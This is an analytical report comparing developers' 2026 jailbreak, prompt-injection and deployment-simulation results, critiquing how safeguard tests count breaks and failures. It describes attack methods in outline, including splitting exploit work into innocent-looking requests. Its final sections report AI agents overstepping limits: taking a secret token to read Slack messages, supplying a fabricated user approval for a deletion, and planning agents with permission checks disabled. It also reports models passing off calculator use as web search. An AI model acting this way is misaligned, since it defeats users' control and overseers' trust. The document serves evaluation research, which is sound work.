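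The system prompt makes more difference than the choice of model. Fable 5.1's failure rate falls from 5.33% through the API with no system prompt to 0.47% with the claude.ai system prompt, which moves the model from last place in the table to a virtual tie for first. The claude.ai figure is the right one for a consumer who happens to bring up a dangerous subject. The API figure is more relevant for a person set on misuse, who can pay for API access and leave the system prompt blank. Neither figure includes the monitoring that Anthropic adds in production.

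The benign requests show that Fable 5.1 doesn't get its score by refusing whole subjects. They also show that the system prompt, which reduces harmful answers by almost five percentage points, increases needless refusals by a third of a point. However, the test excludes the classifiers, whose safety margin still blocks some benign cybersecurity work, so the 0% result doesn't predict how often a security engineer's benign requests will be blocked.

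Anthropic also tests how Claude responds to plainly malicious requests when acting as an agent, again without the production safeguards. The model refused 90.3% of harmful coding requests (61 requests, each run ten times) and 85.7% of 112 harmful computer tasks. A month later, Anthropic (2026) gave comparison figures of 88.5% and 87.5% for Mythos 5.1 in its Transparency Hub summary of Claude Haiku 5.5's results. Anthropic warns that scores for older models shift as it updates its evaluations, so a two-point difference between models from separate cards means little. Comparisons within a card are more reliable, and Fable 5.1 trails Opus 5 on the API by more than twice the stated margin of error.

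### Longer conversations with a simulated user

For the multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts write a persona, aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays the user. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaves appropriately throughout, so one bad answer fails the whole conversation. This is stricter than OpenAI's measure for its mental-health simulations, which is the share of acceptable messages.

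Fable 5.1's scores on three subjects show how much the longer format matters:

| Subject | Single message, API | Single message, claude.ai | Conversation, API | Conversation, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.90% | 99.98% | 84% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 100% | 60% | 94% |
| Elections | 99.67% | 100% | 90% | 88% |

A reader who saw only the single-message scores would think all three subjects were close to solved. Each subject has its own grading rules, so Anthropic advises against comparing scores across subjects. The main weakness its reviewers describe in the self-harm conversations is that the model sometimes acknowledged self-harm as a way to cope with difficult emotions, though the same answers discouraged it and directed the user to human help. That is a real fault when the user is vulnerable, but the 60% score doesn't mean that 40% of conversations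 contained dangerous instructions.

The samples are also small. The margin of error on the 60% is 14 points, about what 50 conversations would give, so the improvement over Mythos 5's 54% could easily be chance. Anthropic puts more weight on what its experts saw in the transcripts. Across several subjects, they found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed an earlier refusal. Academic or historical framing swayed it somewhat more than it had swayed Mythos 5. Its conversation scores were worse than Mythos 5's on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism.

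The simulated user is more persistent than the one in the single-message test, but it is still a fairly weak attacker because it follows a script, gets one conversation per trial, and can't go back to try a better line. In the self-harm tests, it may represent someone in distress rather than an attacker. These scores are probably a much better guide to how the model responds to ordinary people who push than to how it responds to people who search methodically for a way past its safeguards.

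Anthropic keeps changing the tests it reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 introduced harder safeguard tests in February, and the Sonnet 5 card in June updated the surveillance conversations to follow what Anthropic calls "evolving threat vectors". The Fable 5.1 card replaced the influence-operations test with 16 new scenarios of ten conversations each, under stricter grading. So, as with OpenAI's benchmarks, readers can't follow one score across the year, though Anthropic retests earlier models for each card.

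More capable models don't seem to show better judgment in election conversations. Anthropic reports that Haiku 5.5, the small model in its range, behaved appropriately in 99% of these conversations on the API, compared with 90% for Mythos 5.1 in that model's own system card.

### Attacks on the safeguarded model

Anthropic tests Fable 5.1 for cyber misuse with its safeguards on. A probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate classifier model, whose output helps determine whether it is blocked. On most interfaces, blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, so an attacker may still get an answer from that model.

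| Attacker | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 calls per session, eight runs per model | "Comparably robust" to Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, 11 candidate breaks |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | No output that could serve as a weapon |
| Gray Swan, code with known flaws | 24 scenarios | No working exploits |
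| Gray Swan, harmful and dual-use questions | 200 questions | Useful information on two |

The automated attacker is a language model without the usual training to refuse, and it takes the role of a human red-teamer. Each task has a concrete goal, such as a working ransomware attack inside a sealed test environment, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it. This avoids much of the disagreement between judges that affects tests of written answers. The attacker learns when the safeguards have blocked it and can return to an earlier point to try something else, so 400 calls amount to one long adaptive search, and by Kaur's argument each run is a single trial. If the attacker failed at a task in all eight runs, its true chance of success per run could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

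Before this round, Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven and upgraded the check for attackers that cheat. It reran the evaluation on Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, so the comparison with Fable 5 is sound. But "comparably robust" is reassuring only to the extent that Fable 5 was robust.

The contractors' tests cover different kinds of attacker. Trajectory Labs had people work by hand on tasks that each required reproducing an exploit for a publicly documented flaw. 10a Labs combined manual and automated prompts. Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker, Shade, on 200 questions it had written itself, so its results depend the least on how Anthropic thinks a test should be designed. Of these questions, 100 were harmful and 100 were dual-use (useful for attack or defence). Shade succeeded on two questions, both dual-use. Because it failed on all 100 harmful questions, Shade's success rate on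 similar questions is below about 3%.

Anthropic names these firms and gives a measure of effort for each, which OpenAI didn't do for the four organisations that attacked Astra's safeguards.

### How much 74 hours can rule out

Anthropic concludes from this evidence that jailbreaking its safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". The figures from Trajectory Labs allow a rough check. Suppose that testers of a given skill need μ hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and that their chance of finding it is the same in every hour. The probability that they find none in T hours is

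e^(−T/μ)

With T at 74 hours, this gives:

| Average hours needed (μ) | Chance of finding nothing in 74 hours |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06% |
| 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 93% |

So the result is good evidence that such testers would not find a universal jailbreak in a working day or two, but weak evidence on whether finding one would take them 100 hours on average or 1,000, since the result would be unsurprising in either case. That difference matters once the model is public. If a thousand comparable attackers each spent ten hours, they would find about 100 universal jailbreaks in the first case and ten in the second. If a finder posted even one online, other people could use it.

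The calculation leaves out two reasons the result is weaker than the table suggests. Testers learn as they go, so their early hours are probably less productive than later ones would be, and they divided the 74 hours among separate tasks instead of spending them all on a universal method. But it also leaves out that contracted red-teamers are presumably more skilled than most attackers, who would need longer.

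The request counts look more impressive than the hours but add less, because adaptive requests aren't independent trials.

Fable 5 shows that a model can have a serious jailbreak even when Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity one. Anthropic published the model's *System Card* (2026) on June 9. A jailbreak then prompted US export controls, and by July 1 the model was back with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In September, Anthropic wrote that it still had no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5. This can be true because "critical" is the top level of a severity scale that Anthropic uses. The same phrase in the Fable 5.1 card therefore excludes only the worst kind of jailbreak, and not necessarily one serious enough for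 a government to restrict the model.

The attackers that phrase describes also differ from those in the tests. Trajectory Labs' staff were skilled and patient. But a jailbreak counts as critical only if it is easy to discover and use, so the danger is mainly that many less skilled people could use it. Anthropic's claim could still be true even if a capable group did serious damage with a private method that works on one target.

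### Who decides what counts as a break

Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. After reviewing the transcripts, the company concluded that everything Fable 5.1 had done was within Anthropic's policy. In one session the model had found and patched a flaw, which the policy plainly allows. In the other ten, the testers had divided the work into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and had never shown the model the target or the overall aim. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers produced one with help from a second, less capable model.

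The number of breaks therefore depends on the rule for counting them:

| What counts as a break | Number |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 alone produces a working exploit | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 contributes to a working exploit | 4 |
| Fable 5.1 helps with parts of an attack, whether or not it works | 10 |
| The testers report a break | 11 |

Anthropic has good reasons for preferring the top row. Software defenders ask for the same explanations and small programs every day, and a classifier that blocked them all would hurt defenders more than attackers. When the testers did state their objective, the safeguards blocked them. The second model supplied the steps that turned the material into a weapon. Each success took a lot of manual work, and none of the methods worked on other tasks. Anthropic also expects that less capable models could have done about as well on their own, in which case Fable 5.1 added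 little.

The whole argument depends on that last reason, which Anthropic offers as an expectation, without a test result. A simple test would be to give the same people the same tasks and hours with only the weaker model, and count the exploits they produce. If they also produce four, Anthropic is right, but if they produce none, Fable 5.1 made the difference in all four sessions, regardless of how Anthropic's policy treats the individual requests.

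The word "alone" in the top row is hard to defend as a general standard, because real attackers can use as many models as they like. Anthropic's own definition of a jailbreak, in the same chapter, includes "multi-agent pipelines", and OpenAI's threat model for Astra also covers attacks split into permitted steps. In one of the four sessions, an attack on a well-known flaw from 2021, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components and ran the combined program when asked. The other model wrote the part that aimed the program at the target. Only a narrow reading of "break" would exclude that session.

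Anthropic grades the card's new influence-operations conversations more strictly, counting partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful. The difference is fair for judging the model's conduct, because the simulated users in those conversations gradually reveal their intentions, whereas Trajectory Labs' testers hid theirs, and a model can't be blamed for what it couldn't see. But a robustness test is supposed to measure what an attacker can get out of the system, regardless of whether the model was fooled or careless.

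A count of breaks can also fall because Anthropic's policy has changed, rather than because its safeguards have improved. Anthropic has loosened its safeguards on finding vulnerabilities in source code since Fable 5, and Fable 5.1 is allowed to do it. Gray Swan's attacker got the model to identify flaws in its 24 code scenarios and, in some of them, to write inputs demonstrating the flaw. Anthropic doesn't count this as a failure because current policy permits it, though some of it presumably would have counted under the earlier rules. The new policy may well be better, since it helps people fix their own code.

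Mowshowitz similarly complains that when Anthropic assesses risk thresholds in the Fable 5.2 card, it collects a great deal of data and then makes an informal judgment, without making clear what higher biology score would have exceeded the threshold. Mowshowitz also thinks that most of these judgments turn out well. Anthropic's judgment of the 11 candidate breaks, most of which look minor, is probably sound too. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer and ruled after seeing the transcripts. It could easily let the testers publish their own count, using criteria fixed beforehand. To its credit, Anthropic describes the cases it dismissed in enough detail for readers to disagree.

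### Prompt injection and the fallback model

Anthropic's prompt-injection tests show unusually clearly how the number of attempts affects an attacker's success. On a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan built from public competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, down from 6.5% against Fable 5. OpenAI reported 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a Gray Swan collection of almost the same size. Competition attacks work best on the models they were written to attack, so Anthropic leaves those models out of its comparison. This keeps the comparison fair, but the remaining models probably all score better than they should, as in OpenAI's static test.

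The results are much worse when Gray Swan's Shade attacker trains on the same 40 coding scenarios that the test uses, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic also reports results with added probes that look for injected instructions in the material the agent reads.

| Attacker and protection | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Shade | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
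| Earlier Shade, with probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, with probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

Anthropic calls the stronger version a "highly permissive threat model", because real attackers don't know exactly what system they face and risk detection each time they try. This argument is reasonable for an attack on one company but applies less well to mass attacks, because an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, as Anthropic notes in the card.

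Most of the weakness comes from the cyber classifier, which is meant to stop users from misusing the model. It often mistakes these coding sessions for misuse and hands them to Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger Shade and no probes, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and roughly nine in ten of those ended in a successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself did. Part of this difference may arise because Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models, so the attacks may suit Opus 4.8 better. Even so, the classifier was leaving users less protected from attacks by other people. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

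## How Google, xAI and other developers report jailbreak tests

OpenAI and Anthropic publish failure rates, so readers can see how often an attack worked in a particular test. Google's model cards give less information. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the content-safety results come from automated tests, not red-teaming, and each is given as a percentage-point change from an earlier model. A two-point fall in violations could be a drop from 3% to 1%, which removes two thirds of the failures, or from 40% to 38%, which removes only 5% of them. Readers could add up the changes across several cards, but they would still need a starting rate. A later card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, again gives automated results from the development phase.

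Google reports severe risks separately, under its Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers an older model, lists four risk areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation.

The chapter on misuse safeguards in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has one part on adversarial robustness, which deals with jailbreaks, and another on "coverage", which presumably means whether the safeguards catch dangerous requests that nobody has disguised. Google therefore reports ordinary and adversarial results separately, at least for severe risks. The adversarial part covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological harm, while the coverage part also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. Google sets out separate threat models for each area instead of assuming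 a single attacker. Adversarial robustness takes up about four of the report's more than 90 pages, compared with about 15 for harmful manipulation.

Google's launch of Argon is a better sign of how much safeguards mattered to the company. Google released the model on September 30 only to trusted cybersecurity defenders and said it would open it fully once it had improved the safeguards, according to Caixin's *谷歌发布Gemini 4模型 强调安全防“越狱”* (2026), a Chinese news report.

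### xAI's rates with and without a jailbreak

xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, publishes absolute rates. For its older models it used a design that isolates the effect of an attack. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company describes sending thousands of harmful requests in three ways: as they stood, with a jailbreak in the user's message, and with a jailbreak in the system message. Developers who build on the model write the system message, so the third setting assumes an attacker with that kind of access. Because the requests are the same each time, any difference between the rates comes from the jailbreak.

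The table gives the share of harmful requests that two later models answered, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

| Model | Plain request | Jailbreak in user message | Jailbreak in system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1, thinking | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| Grok 4.1, non-thinking | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | 0% | 2% | 0% |

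Grok 4.1 helped with 7% of harmful requests when they were asked plainly, but only 2% when a jailbreak was added. The jailbreaks were probably familiar enough to trigger refusals, while some of the plain requests were not caught. The model's failure rate under attack must still be at least 7%, because an attacker can always leave the jailbreak out.

Grok 4.20 did far worse as an agent than in chat, and this difference was much larger than the effect of adding one of xAI's jailbreaks. It complied with 30% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a public benchmark for agents, and prompt injections succeeded 33% of the time on AgentDojo, another benchmark.

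xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, still separates plain requests from attacks but drops the three matched settings. The general figure now comes from one set of requests and the jailbreak figures from others.

| Share of requests or attacks that got disallowed help | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
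| StrongREJECT (public benchmark) | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Long-horizon jailbreaks | Not given | 1.0% |

Grok 4.6 again looks safer under standard jailbreaks than under general requests, this time 23 times safer. The general set includes requests whose intent is "well-hidden", which may be harder to spot than a known jailbreak. Readers could have checked this if the two tests had used matched requests.

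xAI's StrongREJECT result got worse, while the standard result on its own prompt set improved 18-fold. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts, so if xAI ran each one once, harmful answers rose from about five to about twelve, which could be chance. But StrongREJECT is a public test that xAI didn't design, and its result doesn't support the large improvement on the company's own set.

xAI tests a fairly broad range of attacks with the production safeguards on. It uses published and internally discovered techniques, both in single messages and in long conversations that escalate gradually. xAI doesn't say how many attacks the standard set contains or how many attempts each one gets. The card also has no section on prompt injection, although Grok 4.6 is the default model in xAI's coding agent and its add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

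### Meta and DeepSeek

Meta and DeepSeek have both published figures that distinguish a model's own behavior from the effect of the filters around it, though for much older models. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 gave the percentage change in violations and in needless refusals when Meta added its Llama Guard classifier. DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature* on its R1 model gave rates of unsafe answers with and without jailbreaks, and with and without an external risk-control system.

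That separation matters for these two companies because both have released model weights publicly, and anyone who runs a model on their own computers can leave out the filters. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model, against low-skill attackers. The attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged. The US government has also tested Chinese models.

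### Five models under the same attacks

Developers choose their own prompts, so the best evidence on how models rank comes from outsiders who test every model with the same prompts. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five text models this way in January for *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*. All five have since been replaced. Qwen3-VL comes from the Chinese company Alibaba and Doubao 1.8 from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

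For the ordinary score, the researchers averaged the share of safe answers on five public benchmarks. They used 100 prompts from each of three benchmarks, after removing easy ones, and all 440 from a fourth, SORRY-Bench. They say they ran the fifth, StrongREJECT, in full, but all five scores on it are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that only 60 prompts counted.

The adversarial score is based on 3,000 attacks per model, with 30 jailbreak methods applied to each of 100 harmful requests. The methods included role-play, ciphers, wrapping the request in code, and multi-turn attacks that adapt to the model's answers. The attacker could see only the model's output. An AI judge, Qwen3Guard, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The last column of the table gives the worst-case rate.

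| Model | Ordinary benchmarks | Under attack | Withstood all 30 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% (1st) | 54.3% (1st) | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% (2nd) | 41.2% (3rd) | 2% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% (3rd) | 31.4% (5th) | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% (4th) | 33.4% (4th) | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% (5th) | 46.4% (2nd) | 4% |

GPT-5.2 led both rankings, but four of the ten pairs of models below or including it swapped order. Grok 4.1 Fast rose from last to second because it lost only 20 points under attack, while the others lost between 37 and 51. The researchers' summary describes Grok as last or near-last on every dimension, but their table contradicts this.

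Some of these swaps are better supported than others. Grok trailed Doubao by about 15 points on the ordinary benchmarks but beat it by 15 under attack, and sampling error is unlikely to explain that reversal. The two-point gap between Qwen3-VL and Doubao could easily be chance, since all 3,000 attacks come from 100 requests. So could the gap of two requests between GPT-5.2 and Grok in the last column.

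Qwen3-VL's rank on the ordinary tests is also doubtful, because it comes from a very poor score (45%) on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias that has little to do with requests for harmful help. The researchers had used another Qwen model to filter out the easy BBQ prompts, so the remaining questions may have been ones that Qwen models tend to get wrong, the same selection effect as in OpenAI's static jailbreak test. Without BBQ, Qwen3-VL would average 89.0% and come second. Four of the ten pairs would still swap order, though not the same four.

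GPT-5.2 refused 80.8% of the attacks but gave safe answers to only 54.3%. If both figures are right, more than a quarter of its answers contained both a refusal and something harmful. A model can refuse and then help anyway, but that share seems high, and the two columns may be swapped. The models rank the same on either measure, so the comparison between them still holds, but how safe they are under attack is uncertain.

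Four of the five models scored between 88% and 92% on SORRY-Bench, an ordinary test made up of plain requests that a model should refuse. Under attack, the same four models' scores spanned 23 percentage points. A buyer who saw only the SORRY-Bench scores would have had almost no basis for choosing among them.

But the ranking doesn't always change. When Ma and colleagues ran ordinary and adversarial tests that combined text with images, all five models ranked in the same order on both. GPT-5.2 even did better on the adversarial tests (97.2% against 92.1%), as Grok 4.1 had in xAI's tests, so a test set labelled adversarial isn't necessarily harder.

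Results also varied by language. Under one attack, Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe answers 97% of the time in English but 3% in Chinese. Two months earlier, xAI had disclosed in the Grok 4.1 card that it had mistakenly tested only English prompts for previous cards.

### What a universal jailbreak costs

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by FAR.AI in July 2026, compares newer models and shows a much wider gap. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks, then estimated how much an attacker using their tools would spend to find one.

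Testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost $58 across every area tested, and $24 in cybersecurity alone. These figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold.

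xAI's own figure for Grok 4.5 was a 0.73% failure rate on standard jailbreaks, which sounds incompatible with a $58 price. Both can be true. Imagine a set of 1,000 jailbreaks in which nine work on 80% of requests and the rest never work. The average success rate is 0.72%, yet an attacker who finds any one of the nine can get most of what they want. xAI may also have fixed some weaknesses between July and August, or the two sets of attacks may simply have little in common. But an average over many attacks, most of them useless, says very little about what the best one can do.

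xAI also has a cybersecurity test of its own, HackerBench, which it ran on other companies' models with their normal safeguards on. It ranks two of FAR.AI's four models the other way round.

| Model | Harmful or dual-use requests answered (xAI) | Cost of a universal jailbreak (FAR.AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 7.8% | $58, or $24 for cyber alone |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.7% | More than $14,000 |

This reversal probably comes partly from adding jailbreaks, since xAI doesn't describe any in HackerBench. Differences in the rules probably also contribute, as in SecureBio's test of Astra, because OpenAI may permit some dual-use requests that xAI thinks a model should refuse.

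### Scoring attacks and needless refusals together

A comparison between developers also needs to include how often their models refuse benign requests. Neither Grok 4.5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol refused any benign requests on HackerBench, so Grok didn't get its lower rate by refusing everything.

FORTRESS, a 2025 benchmark from the data company Scale AI, applies the same idea to a wider range of subjects. It has 500 expert-written adversarial prompts on weapons, political violence and crime, each paired with a benign prompt on a similar subject. The risk score comes from a short list of yes-or-no questions about each answer, so it measures how much dangerous content the model gave, not just whether it refused. All the models tested are now old.

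| Model | Risk score (out of 100) | Over-refusal score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| OpenAI o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the best risk score. Compared with Claude, o1 scores 7.6 points worse on risk but 16.6 points better on over-refusal, so Claude comes out ahead overall only if a point of risk matters more than about 2.2 times as much as a point of over-refusal. That weighting is easy to justify for bioweapons but might not be for petty fraud. Preferring Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to defend, since it beats o1 only if a point of over-refusal matters nearly 12 times as much as a point of risk.

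### Comparing figures from different cards

Jailbreak failure rates from different developers' cards usually can't be compared directly. Grok 4.6 failed on 0.04% of xAI's standard jailbreaks, and GPT-6 Astra failed on 8.5% of OpenAI's static cybersecurity attacks, a rate about 200 times higher. The two companies used different attacks, and xAI tested the whole system while OpenAI tested the model alone. If OpenAI's outer safeguards stopped 99.5% of the attacks that got past Astra, the two rates would be about equal, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they stop that many.

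Results reported under the same public benchmark name can still be hard to compare. Ma and colleagues judged 42% of Grok 4.1 Fast's answers on StrongREJECT unsafe, while xAI later reported 1.5% for Grok 4.5. Some of the difference is probably real improvement, but the model, the judge, the number of prompts and perhaps the safeguards also changed, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

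Comparisons within one model card are more reliable than comparisons across cards. But the StrongREJECT row shows that Grok 4.6's improvement on xAI's standard jailbreaks may not carry over to attacks from other sources.

Outside studies use the same prompts and judge for every model, but they apply the tester's rules instead of each developer's. Strictly speaking, they therefore don't measure how often a model complies with its own developer's rules. This matters most for dual-use requests, where reasonable policies differ, and least for requests such as help with a chemical attack, which every major developer forbids.

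Giving every model the same attacks can also be unfair, because a developer may have trained its model against them. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this problem by rewriting known harmful tasks in literary styles while keeping their intent, which tests whether models still refuse when the form is unfamiliar. FAR.AI gives the attacker the same tools against every model to search for attacks that work on each one.

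A different judge or a slightly different list of forbidden requests could reverse a difference of two or three points between developers, but would be much less likely to erase the gap between $58 and $14,000. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence that Grok 4.5 was easier to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. It can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 was harder to jailbreak, because neither was jailbroken.

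## Rates measured on real traffic

In the tests described so far, someone chose the requests. Even OpenAI's Production Benchmarks include only the difficult part of real use. A developer can instead measure the model on requests as they arrive. The adversarial share w is then the same as in actual use, and the developer doesn't need to know its value.

A model has no traffic before its release, however. OpenAI gets round this with deployment simulation, which replays old conversations with the new model.

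### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method in five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
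4. Have an AI grader count each known kind of misbehaviour. Its share of the answers is the forecast for the released model.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

The researchers tried this on four GPT-5-series models, using about 1.3 million conversations. They covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the production results.

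OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast, off by a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator and passes this off as a web search. The researchers expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. But they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

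Models also struggle to recognise replayed conversations as tests. When asked to sort transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluations, but nearly all conventional tests.

The sample covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes Temporary Chats, business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files. Someone planning an attack has good reason to opt out of sharing data, or to use a Temporary Chat or the API, so the simulation probably underrepresents attackers compared with their share of use across all of OpenAI's products.

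### Misbehaviour inside OpenAI and Anthropic

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a simulation based on a different group of users, its own staff. It took 54,218 past tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the final turn of each. Running an unreleased model on live systems would have been dangerous, so another AI model simulated the tools' responses. A judge comparing the original with Astra's version mistook Astra's for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

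A monitor then graded each turn for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behavior that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above (0.135% of tasks) and Astra received 34 (0.063%), a fall of 53%. With counts this small, the true fall could be from about 30% to 70%. Milder flags were far more common, at 19.5% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.6% for Astra.

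Some of that fall may be due to the monitor missing misbehaviour. It relies on the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had expressed such a suspicion, the fall was still about 57%, though this check can't account for suspicions the models didn't write down.

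OpenAI warns that internal and external use differ, and treats the result more as a signal of risk inside the company than as a measure of safety for the public. The difference is especially large for adversarial use, since OpenAI's engineers presumably aren't trying to jailbreak their own coding agent. In the examples OpenAI gives, the user asked for something legitimate and the model overreached. One user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

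Anthropic, which scans its internal traffic after the fact, found that Claude Fable 5.1 got around restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions, usually to finish a task the user had set. In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion and supplied a quotation that the user had never written. It planned to launch other agents with their permission checks disabled in less than 0.001% of completions.

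"Less than 0.01%" is an upper bound, and Anthropic doesn't say how many completions it monitored. Anthropic gave the same upper bound for Claude Opus 5, so readers can't tell from these figures which of the two models behaved better. The monitored traffic also includes test transcripts, so it is an imperfect sample of real use. *Anthropic's Risk Report* covers the monitoring system's limitations in a separate appendix.

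Fable 5.1's rate of 0.01% and Astra's rate of 0.063% don't show which model misbehaves less. OpenAI counts tasks and Anthropic counts completions, and an agent may need many completions for one task. If each task took 100 completions and each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of a violation, about 1% of tasks would contain one. The companies also use different monitors and definitions.

### Hard tests and production rates side by side

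Williams and colleagues compared production rates with the hard-prompt results in OpenAI's system cards, across nine content policies and three model changes. The table shows selected cases where the two differ in direction or size.

| Policy | Models | Unsafe answers, hard prompts | Unsafe answers per 100,000, production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 |
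| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5 to 5.1 | 1.8% to 4.1% | 35.2 to 19.7 |
| Hate | GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 15.9% to 2.1% | 38.0 to 17.8 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 7.7% to 0.0% | 13.2 to 11.4 |
| Extremism | GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 0.0% to 0.0% | 0.8 to 4.6 |

Across all 27 comparisons, the hard prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in 16 and the simulation in 20. In the 13 comparisons where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the hard prompts were right in 7 and the simulation in 12. Three of the hard prompts' six misses in that group were on extremism, where no model ever failed the test, so it could not show a change.

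The row on sexual content gives the most reason to doubt predictions based on hard prompts. A reader of the system cards would have expected GPT-5.2 to produce less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1, but users got about two thirds more of it. The simulation also failed to predict the increase. It gave GPT-5.2 a rate of 37.8 per 100,000 when replaying GPT-5.1's conversations, and 100.3 when replaying what appear to be GPT-5.2's own. If the simulation worked the same way both times, the requests changed more than the model did. A production rate depends on what users ask for as well as how the model responds, so a rise doesn't prove that the model got worse.

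For one update to GPT-5, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also reports both compliance rates on more than 1,000 hard conversations per subject and the estimated fall in non-compliant answers in production. Converting the compliance rates into falls in non-compliant answers makes the two measures comparable.

| Subject | Compliance, hard tests | Fall in failures, hard tests | Fall in failures, production |
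|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 97% | 94% | About 80% |

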